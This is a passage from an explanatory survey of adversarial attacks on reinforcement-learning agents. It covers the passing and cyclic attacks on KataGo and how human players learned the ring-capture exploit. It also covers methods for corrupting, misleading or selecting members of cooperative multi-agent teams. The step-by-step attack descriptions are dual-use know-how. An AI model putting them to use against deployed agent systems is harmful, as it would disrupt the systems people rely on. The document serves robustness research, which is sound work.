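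Training budgets are also hard to compare. Wu and colleagues stopped both methods after 20 million steps, though their method also had to train two additional networks. Jiang and colleagues' method chooses a reward function by briefly training 16 attackers, then trains and fine-tunes a final one. Their paper doesn't report the total number of steps or the number of runs. With the same budget, they could have trained a plain attacker several times and kept the best one.

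Choosing the best of several methods after the fact has a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues report that the best of their four bonuses did better than the older attack against 15 of 22 single robots, tied against 3, and did worse against 4. If all five attacks were equally good and their results differed only by luck, the best of four would still beat the fifth about 80% of the time, or about 15 times in 19. The policy-coverage bonus alone did better than the older attack against 13 robots and worse against 7, which is only weak evidence of an advantage.

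More runs against the same victim can't show whether a method works against other victims. Wu and colleagues tested two victims, one in each game, and Zheng and colleagues used only two games with an opponent.

Nobody has computed the best attack in any of these games, so the comparisons can't show how far the learned attacks fall short of it. The only known upper limit on an attack's win rate is 100%. Guo and colleagues' attack won 98% of games in StarCraft II, so the best attack there could improve on it by at most two percentage points. Against the runner in You Shall Not Pass, the best attack's win rate could be up to 14 points higher than any in the table.

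## Experiments and human games against superhuman Go programs

The robot victims reacted to each moment without planning ahead. Gleave had expected programs that look ahead to be much harder to attack. He later tested this with Tony Wang and others on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The attacker they trained won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at a setting that plays far better than the best humans. People then learned the attack and won with it too.

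### Go, KataGo and visits

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the group and takes its stones off the board. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores its stones and the territory it surrounds. In these experiments, White also got 6.5 points for moving second.

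KataGo, created by David Wu, uses a neural network with two main outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning. Before it moves, KataGo builds a tree of possible continuations by *Monte Carlo tree search*. One *visit* is a single walk down this tree, from the current position to a position that the tree doesn't yet contain, which the network then evaluates. At each of KataGo's own turns along the way, the walk takes the move with the highest

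average value + α p √(n − 1) / (1 + m),

where p is the policy's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to the position, m is the number of visits to the move, and α is a constant.

For example, with α = 1 and 101 visits to a position, a move with an average value of 0.6, a probability of 0.5 and 60 visits gets 0.6 + 0.5 × 10/61 = 0.68. A second move with an average value of 0.5, a probability of 0.3 and 5 visits gets 0.5 + 0.3 × 10/6 = 1.0, so the next walk tries the second move. At the opponent's turns, the walk uses the same rule to favour moves that are bad for KataGo. When the visits run out, KataGo tends to play the move with the most visits. With a single visit, it plays directly from the policy output, which is called playing "without search" below.

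### Searching with a model of the victim

In self-play, one network can supply the moves of both sides, since the opponent is a copy. An attacker that searched this way would plan against an opponent that plays like the attacker, and KataGo doesn't. Wang and colleagues changed the search so that it treats the two sides differently:

1. At the attacker's turns, the walk uses the formula above with the attacker's own network.
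2. At the victim's turns, the program gives the position to the victim's network and draws a move from its policy output.
3. When the walk reaches a new position, the program adds it to the tree. The averages leave out unfinished positions in which it is the victim's turn.

The second step needs the victim's outputs but not its weights, which is the gray-box access described earlier. ISMCTS-BR, the attack by Timbers and colleagues, also uses the victim's policy in its search.

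The variants of this search, called A-MCTS, differ in how well they predict the victim:

| Variant | Predicted victim move | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | a draw from the victim's policy output | one network evaluation |
| A-MCTS-S++ | the same, averaged over rotations and reflections of the board | up to 8 evaluations |
| A-MCTS-R | the result of a new search by the victim | as many evaluations as the victim has visits |
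| A-MCTS-VM (proposed only) | a draw from a copy of the victim's network, retrained to predict the victim's moves in these games | one evaluation, plus the extra training |

A-MCTS-S models KataGo exactly when KataGo plays without search. When KataGo searches, its search is part of its policy, so A-MCTS-S plans against a different and weaker victim. A-MCTS-R corrects this, but an attacker using 600 visits against a victim using 4,096 would need about 2.5 million evaluations per move.

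An attacker can sometimes avoid a mistake by simulating only a small part of the victim's search. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, found five games in which the attacker reached a won position against KataGo playing with a million visits, but then lost. In each game, the attacker made its mistake while modeling KataGo as playing without search. With 10 simulated victim visits, A-MCTS-R found the right move in two of the five positions. It needed 100 visits for the third, 10,000 for the fourth and 100,000 for the fifth.

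### Starting with weak victims

The attacker began with random weights. Gray-box access rules out copying KataGo's weights, and a copy might have become a better Go player instead of finding a weakness. But a random network loses almost every game to KataGo, so it learns very little from a win-or-lose reward.

The attacker is trained with KataGo's method, which partly solves this problem by also training the network to predict other things, such as who will own each point at the end of the game. The attacker can therefore learn something about Go from games it loses.

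Wang and colleagues also trained the attacker against increasingly strong victims. They could do this because KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history. For their strongest attack, they began with an early network playing without search and moved to a later one whenever the attacker won more than half its games. After eleven networks, they kept the newest and raised its visits from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and eventually 131,072. They required a 75% win rate before most of these increases. The attacker always had 600 visits and used a small network that needs about a fiftieth of the computation of the newest victim's network.

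### The passing attack

The first attack wins by getting KataGo to pass too early. *Pass attack*, from FAR AI (the research organisation where several of the team worked), describes how the attacker takes one corner and scatters weak stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo surrounds them. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes instead. The attacker then passes too, which ends the game.

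The games used a version of Tromp-Taylor, a simple set of rules that a computer can score automatically. An empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones. The scattered stones therefore cancel most of KataGo's territory, while the attacker's corner counts in full.

Against the newest KataGo network without search, the attack won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Training the attack took 20.4 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, KataGo predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but lost by about 86.

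A little search stops this attack. When the search follows KataGo's pass with the attacker's pass, it reaches a finished game and uses the actual score instead of the network's mistaken estimate. When KataGo used 8 visits, the attacker won 15% of games with A-MCTS-S and 88% with A-MCTS-R. At 16 visits, even A-MCTS-R won only 8%, and at 32 or more the attack failed.

### The dispute over the scoring rules

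When the first version of the paper appeared in November 2022, many Go players said that the attacker had won on a technicality. At the end of a game, human players agree on which stones are dead (certain to be captured if play went on) and remove them before counting. By that convention, KataGo would have won the published games easily. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* (2022), a discussion on a Go server's forum, one player wrote that the team had beaten the ruleset, not KataGo. Another would have loved to see a "true" attack but wasn't sure one was possible.

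The objection would be decisive if KataGo had trained under human rules and the team had scored it under others. Several critics assumed this in *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, a LessWrong forum discussion. One of them pointed out that KataGo's training rules do remove some dead stones.

However, those rules remove stones only from territory whose surrounding group is *pass-alive*, meaning the opponent couldn't capture it even with unlimited moves in a row. KataGo's surrounding stones in the published games weren't pass-alive, so it would have lost under its training rules too. The critic checked the definition and withdrew the claim. KataGo's network also receives the rules in force as an input, and the team had switched off the optional features that make it pass sooner to please human opponents.

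A second, stronger objection was that few people use KataGo's network without the search it is meant to guide, so an error that a few visits correct has little practical importance. The first preprint had reported a win rate above 80% against KataGo with 64 visits, but David Wu could not get KataGo to pass in the published positions when it used any search. When Wang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with settings closer to those of real matches, the attack no longer worked at 64 visits. Although the critics were wrong about the rules, they were right that the passing attack was no threat to KataGo as people use it.

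### The cyclic attack

To force the attacker to find a different strategy, Wang and colleagues forbade KataGo to pass while it had any legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The passing attack then lost every game. The restriction hardly affected the strength of KataGo, which won 461 of 1,000 games against its unrestricted version when both had 2,048 visits.

The restriction created a new weakness. In some positions, whoever moves first in a corner loses stones there, so the right move is to pass. One attacker, which started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up such positions. It beat the restricted version consistently but lost to ordinary KataGo.

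The main attacker found a weakness that both versions share. It captures a large group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed ring. Captured stones are off the board under any rules, and six published wins against KataGo with 10 million visits had margins of 89.5 to 167.5 points, so the scoring objection doesn't apply. The table gives results against KataGo without the restriction on passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
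|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

With only 50 games, two standard errors on either side of 72% give a range of roughly 59% to 85%. The attacker clearly wins more than half its games, but the drop from 82% to 72% could be due to chance. At 10 million visits, KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel, which makes it somewhat weaker than it would be with the same number of visits on one thread. Using one thread was impractical because a move at this setting takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

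Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, just under 14% of the team's lower-bound estimate of 15,881 GPU-days for KataGo. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6% of that estimate, already won 94% of its games against the restricted KataGo with 4,096 visits. The attacker trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo. Most of its training computation went into the victim's searches late in the curriculum.

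### What happens on the board

FAR AI's *Game analysis* follows one of the attacker's wins against the restricted KataGo with 1,600 visits. The attacker opens so badly that by move 9 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%. From move 20 the attacker builds a small square group that looks dead in one quarter of the board, and KataGo's stones close around it. From move 74 the attacker slowly surrounds KataGo's stones, which now form a ring with attacking stones inside and outside.

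Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might find, but after that the ring was lost. In another game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning fell from 91% to under 1% within two moves, returned to over 99%, and then fell, rose and fell again before the capture.

David Wu's explanation is that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. KataGo's network is convolutional, he notes in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post about the attack. Each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, so a count of liberties has to travel along a group one stone at a time. Suppose each stone adds its own liberties to the number it receives and passes on the total. In a line of stones with five liberties, the total at the far end is 5. A ring has no far end, so if it has five liberties,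 the total is 5 after one lap and 10 after two, which can make a ring that is about to die look completely safe.

An algorithm that kept track of which points it had already counted would avoid the mistake but is harder to learn. David Wu estimates that large rings of this kind occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so self-play rarely rewarded the network for learning such an algorithm.

The evidence supports at least the claim that the ring matters. Editing a misjudged position to break the ring, while leaving the rest of the tactical situation intact, usually removes the misjudgement. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed in this way and found a few channels in layer 26 of the network whose activations changed across the whole board. Neither test shows the double counting itself, and David Wu was a little over 70% confident in the general account. The post's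 author doubted that it was the whole story, because KataGo correctly solves simpler problems about surrounded groups. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, so KataGo should solve them if his account is right.

### How far more search helps

Pelrine picked ten games that KataGo had lost and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo played a losing move in all ten positions with its original 1,600 visits, but a winning move in eight of them with 500,000. The games were against an earlier attacker, which had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits.

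The final attacker sets deeper traps. In 25 wins by each attacker, Pelrine counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to escape and the capture. The average was 6.4 for the earlier attacker against KataGo with 1,600 visits and 8.4 for the final attacker against KataGo with 10 million. The difference is about 2.5 times its standard error. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it did not find a winning move even with a billion. Search makes KataGo more robust, but an attacker that trains against more search can recover much of its lost effectiveness.

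The attacker did best against a victim using 4,096 visits when it used 128 to 600 itself. More search did not help and may have made its results worse.

### A weak player that beats a strong one

The attackers beat KataGo despite being weak Go players. If they had won by playing better Go, they would have shown only that KataGo can be improved. Wang, a novice at Go, beat the cyclic attacker twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. FAR AI's *Human games* also records his two wins over the passing attacker, both by more than 250 points. The team then put the cyclic attacker on KGS, a public Go server, for a month. It played over 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

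In these games the attacker's search assumed that its opponent would play like KataGo, so it may have won fewer games than it could have. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of the opponent would have changed much, because the attack already does poorly against some other versions of KataGo. The final attacker did worse against one of KataGo's earliest networks than against its newest, because the early network made many unnecessary defensive moves and some of them happened to save the ring.

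The attacker also played two other strong programs without further training, while still modelling its opponents as KataGo. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo.

Win rates this far below half don't prove that either program is exploitable, but they suggest a weakness because a novice-level player should never win. One of the team calculated that a 3.5% win rate against the world's top-ranked human would place a player among the world's best 250, and these programs are stronger than that human. The attacker's wins also came from capturing rings. David Wu gave test positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, and all of them badly misjudged the rings too.

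### Human players repeat the attack

Pelrine, a strong amateur but not a professional, studied the attacker's games and then used its method without a computer's help. The record in FAR AI's account is:

| Opponent | Setting | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program on KGS | normal game | won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | nine-stone handicap in the program's favour | won |
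| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | won 6 of 9 |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | won |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | won |

JBXKata005 was the strongest program available on the server at the time, and its operators had no connection with the team. In the one loss, Pelrine captured the ring but the program was still ahead on points. A nine-stone handicap lets the program start with nine stones on the board, and a top professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Wang and colleagues report that other players have since used the attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

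A player with an even chance in each game would win 14 or more out of 15 about once in 2,000 attempts, so the first result is strong evidence that Pelrine had a better than even chance. Winning 6 out of 9 is much weaker evidence, since an evenly matched player would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. The single wins show that the attack can work at 100,000 visits, but not how often.

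A trained attacker's wins might depend on exact arrangements of stones that cause errors in one network, or on a fault in the team's modified copy of KataGo. The human games rule out both explanations, because Pelrine had no access to the program's estimates during play and faced software that other people had set up. The weakness must therefore be a general pattern that a person can recognise and recreate in new positions.

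The LessWrong post describes the attack as a series of steps. The player makes a small living group in the program's territory, lets the program surround it, loosely surrounds the program's surrounding stones, and then starts filling their liberties. The program usually plays elsewhere until it is too late. Someone could learn such an attack on a public program and use it against a private one they could not practise on.

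These games don't show that people could have found the weakness unaided. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for analysis, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it this way. A program found the attack, but carrying it out takes a good player, so Engadget's title, *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, is accurate.

### Whether "superhuman" is still the right word

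Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's strength with Elo ratings, a scale on which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games out of eleven. They rate KataGo at about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional, and at about 4,500 with 512 visits. The best human rating at the time was 3,845. The estimates for KataGo come from a chain of matches between programs, starting with an early version of ELF OpenGo that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. This method assumes that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. KataGo violates that assumption by losing to an attacker that a novice can beat, so the ratings describe only its results against ordinary opponents.

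KataGo has remained stronger than humans in ordinary play. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match against it. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), Shin received a two-stone handicap and more time because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values the handicap at about 17 points and reports that Shin had five hours per game and KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

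Shin lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points, becoming the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026). He won the third by 11.5 points (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). Both margins are smaller than the value of the handicap, which suggests that KataGo would have been ahead in an even game. The comparison is rough because players take different risks when they start behind.

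Readers of the LessWrong post disagreed about who deserves credit for Pelrine's wins. One argued that a computer had beaten KataGo, since the strategy came from a training run that used a large fraction of KataGo's computation. The post's author compared Pelrine to a chess player who prepares for a match with a computer's help but is still the one who wins the game. The author has the better case, because Pelrine had to adapt a general idea to every new position without help. Who gets the credit doesn't affect how reliable KataGo is.

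KataGo is therefore superhuman against people who play normal Go, but that does not mean no human can beat it. The best player in the world needed a two-stone head start, whereas Pelrine, an amateur, gave a KataGo-based program nine stones and won. The two results involve different versions, and by 2026 KataGo's training had included positions with rings for more than three years.

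## Experiments on attacks against teams of agents

KataGo lost to the cyclic attack because it misjudged a type of position, but a team can fail because of one corrupted member even when everyone else plays as well as possible. Suppose a scout sees which of two doors is open and tells a carrier, who has to choose a door without looking. The team earns 10 if the carrier picks the open door and loses 10 otherwise. If the scout is honest, following the advice earns the team 10 every time, and no other policy for the carrier does as well. But if the scout is corrupted and always names the wrong door, a carrier with the same policy loses the team 10 every time.

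A carrier who ignores the advice and tosses a coin averages 0, whether the scout is honest or corrupted. If the scout is corrupted with probability c, following the advice averages 10(1 − 2c), which is better than tossing a coin as long as c is below 1/2. An equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees a minimum average payoff against any opponent, but cooperation offers no similar guarantee. In this example, following the advice is the best policy with an honest scout and also the policy that a corrupted scout can hurt most. A successful attack on a team therefore doesn't prove that the victims were badly trained.

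Bad training can still make the team more vulnerable. If honest scouts always speak immediately, the carrier's return doesn't depend on what it would do after a long silence, so training doesn't teach it to respond sensibly to one. A corrupted scout can exploit this by staying silent.

### One corrupted teammate

*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated an early attack on a team of agents. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a two-step attack. It first learns a harmful policy, then uses gradients to find false observations that make the victim follow that policy. The attacker needs the victim's weights and control over its observations. PA-AD later divided the work between its director and actor in a similar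 way.

Li, Guo and colleagues propose Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI), an attack that takes over one agent and trains it to mislead the others. The attacker can't choose which agent it controls and doesn't know the victims' weights or rewards. It sees the full state while training in simulation, but during the attack it has only its own history, so it faces a POMDP.

AMI adds a bonus for influencing the victims. A common measure of influence between agents is *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one agent's action reduces the uncertainty about another's. For the attacker's action a, the victims' current actions v and one victim's next action v′, it is

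H(v′ | s, v) − H(v′ | s, v, a),

where H is the uncertainty in bits. The trouble, according to Li and colleagues, is that the attacker can raise this number by adapting its own actions to the victims' behaviour, which makes a more informative about v′ without changing v′.

Mutual information can also reward the wrong behaviour even when the attacker really does influence the victim. Suppose a victim retreats 10% of the time after the attacker advances and 80% of the time after the attacker falls back, and the attacker wants it to retreat. Always falling back is best, but then the attacker's action never varies, so the mutual information is zero. Choosing each action half the time gives about 0.4 bits, close to the maximum, but the victim then retreats only 45% of the time.

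AMI's one-way measure avoids this. A network learns to predict each victim's next action from the state and all agents' current actions. AMI averages this prediction over the actions the attacker's policy might take, then rewards the attacker more the closer the average is to a target action. In the example, if the target is "retreat", the attacker earns the largest bonus when the victim always retreats.

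A second learner, used only during training, sees the full state and picks a target action for each victim at each step. It receives the attacker's reward, so it learns which combinations of victim actions hurt the team in the long run. Li and colleagues say they prove that this learner's value estimates converge to the optimal ones. But their update rule averages over the current policies instead of taking a maximum, so the estimates converge to the value of those policies, which may be far from optimal.

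### StarCraft, shared bodies and ten real robots

Li and colleagues compared AMI with three attacks by Gleave, Wu, Guo and their respective colleagues, and with a fourth adapted from work on false observations. The victims were teams in six StarCraft II battles and six tasks in multi-agent MuJoCo, where several agents control the joints of one simulated robot. Over five training runs per task, AMI was the strongest attack in 10 of the 12 tasks. The paper shows these results as training curves without a table of final scores, so the number of tasks in which AMI was strongest is more informative than the size of its gains.

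One StarCraft battle shows how the influence works. Ten soldiers face eleven enemies and need to arrive together and shoot the same enemy. Under AMI, some of the victims took a detour, so the team met the enemy in two groups. The victims also spread their fire over several enemies. The corrupted soldier eventually walked up to the enemy and died.

The MuJoCo tasks are weaker evidence that the attack influences the victims' decisions. In HalfCheetah 6x1, each of six agents controls one joint of a running robot. A corrupted agent can slow the robot by pushing its joint the wrong way, however well the other five respond. The choice of bonus still mattered there, since AMI did worse than the attack with no bonus when Li and colleagues put the two-way term back into the bonus.

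They also ran the attack on ten small wheeled robots that had to gather in one place. The victims and attackers trained in simulation, and their policies stayed fixed on the real robots. The attacker's score was based on the distances between the robots. In ten real trials per method, AMI's average score was 5.43 higher than that of the next best attack, a statistically significant difference.

The robots' behaviour is more informative than this score. Under the older attacks, the corrupted robot drove away and the other nine gathered as usual, so the attacks removed a member of the team but didn't mislead the rest. Under AMI, one of the nine joined the corrupted robot instead of the group, so the attack did manipulate a victim, but only one. Li and colleagues didn't test a teammate that acts at random, so their StarCraft and MuJoCo results don't show whether the attack manipulated the other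 agents or only deprived them of a useful teammate.

### Attackers who see only part of the game

When several attackers each see only part of the game, their problem is a Dec-POMDP. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studies this case in two simple two-dimensional chase games. The victims are a team of predators that see everything and follow fixed policies. The attackers control the prey, which move faster but may not see all the predators. The experiments hide predators from the prey at random, when they are beyond a certain distance, or when they are inside a forest.

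SUB-PLAY splits the attackers' problem by how many predators an attacking prey can see. Against three predators there are four subgames, for zero to three visible predators, and each prey trains a separate policy for each subgame. During the attack, a prey counts the predators it can see and switches to the matching policy.

Some subgames are rare, so their policies get little training. In one example, prey saw no predators in 4% of steps, one in 8%, two in 24% and all three in 65%. SUB-PLAY therefore copies experience between subgames, with a higher probability if the receiving subgame is rare and if the two subgames are similar. With the settings that Ma and colleagues used, their formula gives a probability of 0.59 for copying a step with three visible predators into the training data for zero visible predators, and 0.12 for the opposite direction.

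The program also keeps the best version of each policy found so far. The table shows how often three predators caught two prey under different combinations of these ideas. "Plain attack" is Gleave and colleagues' method with a multi-agent learning algorithm.

| Prey | Each predator hidden 25% of the time | Predators visible only within 0.5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 92.0% | 93.6% |
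| Plain attack | 78.2% | 72.8% |
| Subgames only | 83.0% | 76.5% |
| Subgames and shared experience | 61.7% | 70.0% |
| Subgames and best versions kept | 73.1% | 73.5% |
| All three | 57.9% | 56.3% |

Splitting the game by itself made the attack worse, because it also split the training data. Sharing experience more than made up for this.

Ma and colleagues measure performance by combining the catch rate with the number of collisions. In all their settings, SUB-PLAY reduced the predators' performance to between 52% and 59% of what it was against simple prey that move in straight lines. The reduction was larger than the plain attack's by 32% when predators were hidden at random, 27% with limited range and 50% with the forest. SUB-PLAY took about twice as long to train, which may account for some of the gain.

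SUB-PLAY also did well against newer methods. It had the lowest catch rate in 65 of 100 settings, compared with 22 for an adaptation of the staged training used against KataGo, 11 for the method of Guo and colleagues, and 2 for the plain attack. The two newer methods had extra information about the victims, so the comparison if anything favoured them.

### How much a narrower view costs the attacker

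Limiting what the prey could see hardly weakened SUB-PLAY. Two prey were caught in 62.6% of episodes when they saw every predator, in 57.9% when each predator was hidden a quarter of the time, and in 63.8% when they saw no predators. The average number of collisions rose more clearly, from 3.3 when they saw every predator to 4.5 when they saw none. Reducing the range of vision from 2.0 to 0.5 units had no consistent effect.

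The prey had learned a tactic that needs little information. They fled at full speed in different directions to the edge of the map and stayed there, trying to dodge the predators. A narrow view would probably weaken an attack much more if the attack depended on luring a particular predator into a particular mistake.

An attacker can always ignore extra information. So unless the better result with some predators hidden is due to chance, the fully informed prey didn't learn their best attack. The gap is only about two standard errors for 1,000 test episodes, so the evidence is modest. Ma and colleagues suggest that hiding some observations may make early training easier.

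SUB-PLAY's policies also have no memory and act only on the current observation, so a prey loses track of a predator as soon as it disappears from view. A network with memory, such as an LSTM, would have been a natural comparison, because it could track where a hidden predator was last seen and also learn how to act when few predators are visible.

Ma and colleagues also tested the prey against predators that follow simple rules, which helps show whether the prey were exploiting the trained predators' flaws or were just good at running away. Against the rule-following predators, the SUB-PLAY prey were caught in 30.7% of episodes and the simple prey in 26.1%. Against the trained predators, the figures were 57.9% and 90.0%. The SUB-PLAY prey's advantage was therefore specific to the predators they had trained against, as one would expect if they exploited those predators' habits.

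### Choosing whom to corrupt

AMI always took over the first agent in the team. An attacker who can choose could do more harm, but may have a huge number of choices. There are about 4.4 billion ways to pick 8 agents out of 64, and more than 10¹³⁹ ways to pick 100 out of 1,000. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

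min over K, min over π of J(K, π),

where K is a set of k agents to corrupt, π is their attack policy and J is the team's expected return. The outer problem chooses the agents, and the inner one trains them.

Li and colleagues state that a most harmful choice of K and π always exists. To prove it, they treat the fixed victims as part of the environment, cite a textbook result that each set of agents has a best attack, and then pick the best of the finitely many sets. The textbook result concerns *mean-field control*, which describes a large population by the share of agents in each state instead of tracking every agent. The conclusion holds without this approximation, because the existence proof given earlier covers an attacker who chooses which agents to take over.

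Choosing the set is NP-hard even if the inner problem is trivial. Suppose each agent keeps certain machines running, and corrupting it stops those machines. Finding the k agents whose corruption stops the most machines is the *maximum coverage problem*, which is NP-hard. Picking the most harmful agent at each step can miss the best set. For example, suppose agent A runs machines 1 to 4, B runs 1, 2 and 5, and C runs 3, 4 and 6. An attacker who can corrupt two agents and starts with A stops only five machines, while corrupting B and C stops all six.

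### Scoring a set without training its attack

Training an attack for every candidate set would take far too long, so Li and colleagues estimate the damage from recordings of normal play. They learn how much return each agent would receive if it were corrupted to a degree ε and a share ξ of the whole team were corrupted. At each step, the estimate subtracts a penalty of

(ε + ξ + εξ) ‖Q‖

from the ordinary value. Q is the list of values of the agent's actions in normal play, and ‖Q‖ is a measure of the size of the numbers in it. The three terms stand for damage through the agent itself, through its teammates and through the combination. A program can then add agents one at a time, either greedily or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to look further ahead, and each new agent's score is the further drop in the estimated return.

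Li and colleagues also claim to prove that solving the two levels separately in this way preserves the best solution, but this claim is too strong. Suppose an agent's two actions are worth 3 and 1. Under the measure used in their experiments, ‖Q‖ is 3 + 1 = 4, but an attacker who forces the worse action reduces the team's value by only 2. Adding 100 to both values raises ‖Q‖ to 204 but leaves the real loss at 2. The penalty allows for changes that no attacker could make, because an attacker can't lower the probability of one action without raising that of another. The derivation also holds Q at its value in normal play, although a lasting attack would change it. So the set with the worst estimate may not be the most harmful one.

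The estimate is still good for ranking sets. Li and colleagues trained real attacks for a range of sets, and the correlation between estimated and actual results was 0.97 in one game and 0.91 in another.

They tested both versions on a battle between two armies, a taxi-dispatch problem, and a flock that follows fixed rules. In 17 of 18 tasks, each version did more damage than all five alternatives, which included random choice and picking the agents that can see the most teammates. The exception was a taxi task with 100 agents, 16 of them corrupted, where the RL version did worse than random choice. The table shows the team's average return in the battle, where lower numbers mean more damage:

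| Agents | Corrupted | Random choice | Best other alternative | Greedy version | RL version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 298 | 295 | 288 | 282 |
| 64 | 16 | 97 | 81 | 72 | 78 |
| 64 | 32 | −153 | −198 | −214 | −930 |
| 144 | 18 | 731 | 650 | 611 | 505 |
| 144 | 36 | 250 | 131 | 86 | 86 |
| 144 | 72 | −1,809 | −2,354 | −2,580 | −2,838 |

Some of these gains are small. In the first row, random choice had a standard deviation of 77 across five runs, so a difference of 16 or 17 is weak evidence by itself. The main evidence for the method is how consistently it won.

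The estimates also show which agents are most damaging to corrupt. In the battle, these were the agents on the side nearest the enemy. An agent in the middle of the crowd sees more teammates but does less of the fighting. In the taxi problem, the most damaging agents were near the centre of the map, where most ride requests are. The method needs recordings of every agent's states, actions and rewards, which the team's operator is much more likely to have than an outsider.

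### Attackers with very little access

At the other extreme, *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* studies what an attacker can do without seeing the victims' actions or rewards. The attack again works through perception, by adding small errors to the victims' observations, and it targets cooperation directly. For example, if two soldiers have to shoot the weakest enemy, the attacker only has to make them disagree about which enemy that is.

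The first attack, Misalign, trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates. The predictions are usually accurate because agents that see the same scene have related observations. The attacker then looks for small changes to the observations that make the predictions as inaccurate as possible. Recordings of 1,000 steps were enough to train the network. Misalign often matched or beat an attack that learns to imitate the victims and must see their actions to do so.

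The second attack, Hadamard, has no access to the observations. It adds a fixed pattern of errors to each agent's observation, and the patterns are perpendicular. For two agents that each observe four numbers, the patterns could be (+, +, +, +) and (+, −, +, −), multiplied by the largest allowed error. In 6 of 10 food-gathering tasks, Misalign or Hadamard did at least as well as the imitation attack. But in 3 of 6 StarCraft battles, Hadamard was hardly better than random noise.

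Returns can understate the damage an attack does. In one of the food-gathering tasks, Misalign made episodes almost four times as long at the largest error size. A team of real robots that still finished the job would use much more time and energy.

### Teams that fail without an attacker

Trained teams sometimes fail without being attacked, which matters when judging how much harm an attack has added. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) ran trained teams from random starting positions in four games. They counted an episode as a failure if its reward was more than two standard deviations below the team's average. Between 0% and 5.6% of episodes failed, depending on the game and the training method.

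They also propose DisQ, a method for finding such failures that takes little compute. Agents that share a reward should estimate about the same return from the same situation. If one estimates 100 and another estimates 20, at least one estimate is wrong, and the agents may be about to work against each other. DisQ compares these estimates at the start of each episode and runs only the episodes where they differ widely.

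In a game where one agent tells another where to go and each had trained its own network, DisQ combined with a genetic search found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. A failure here was an episode with a reward in roughly the lowest 5% from random testing. In a coin-collecting game with separately trained agents, DisQ gave no significant improvement, probably because the starting position in that game has little effect on the result.

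Gross and colleagues point out that a low reward doesn't prove that poor coordination caused the failure, since a single agent may have played badly. An attacker with access to the agents' value estimates could use the same signal to look for situations worth steering a team into, but Gross and colleagues didn't test this.

### Safety limits that break while the reward holds

An attack may do harm that doesn't appear in the team's reward. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* studies teams trained to maximise a reward while keeping a separate safety cost low. Its MinMax attack first searches for the actions by compromised agents that would do the most harm even if their healthy teammates tried to compensate. It then searches for small errors in the compromised agents' observations that lead them to take those actions. The attacker needs full access to the policies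 and value estimates.

The table shows the average reward and safety cost in a simulated hand-manipulation task with six agents, three of them compromised. The rows are four training methods, and MinMax here is the version that aims to raise the safety cost:

| Victims' training | No attack: reward / cost | Random noise: reward / cost | MinMax: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526 / 66 | 497 / 129 | 538 / 130 |
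| MAPPO-Lag | 619 / 0 | 597 / 0 | 627 / 21 |
| WCMASAC | 633 / 7 | 610 / 8 | 635 / 26 |
| HASAC-Lag | 543 / 27 | 502 / 47 | 552 / 47 |

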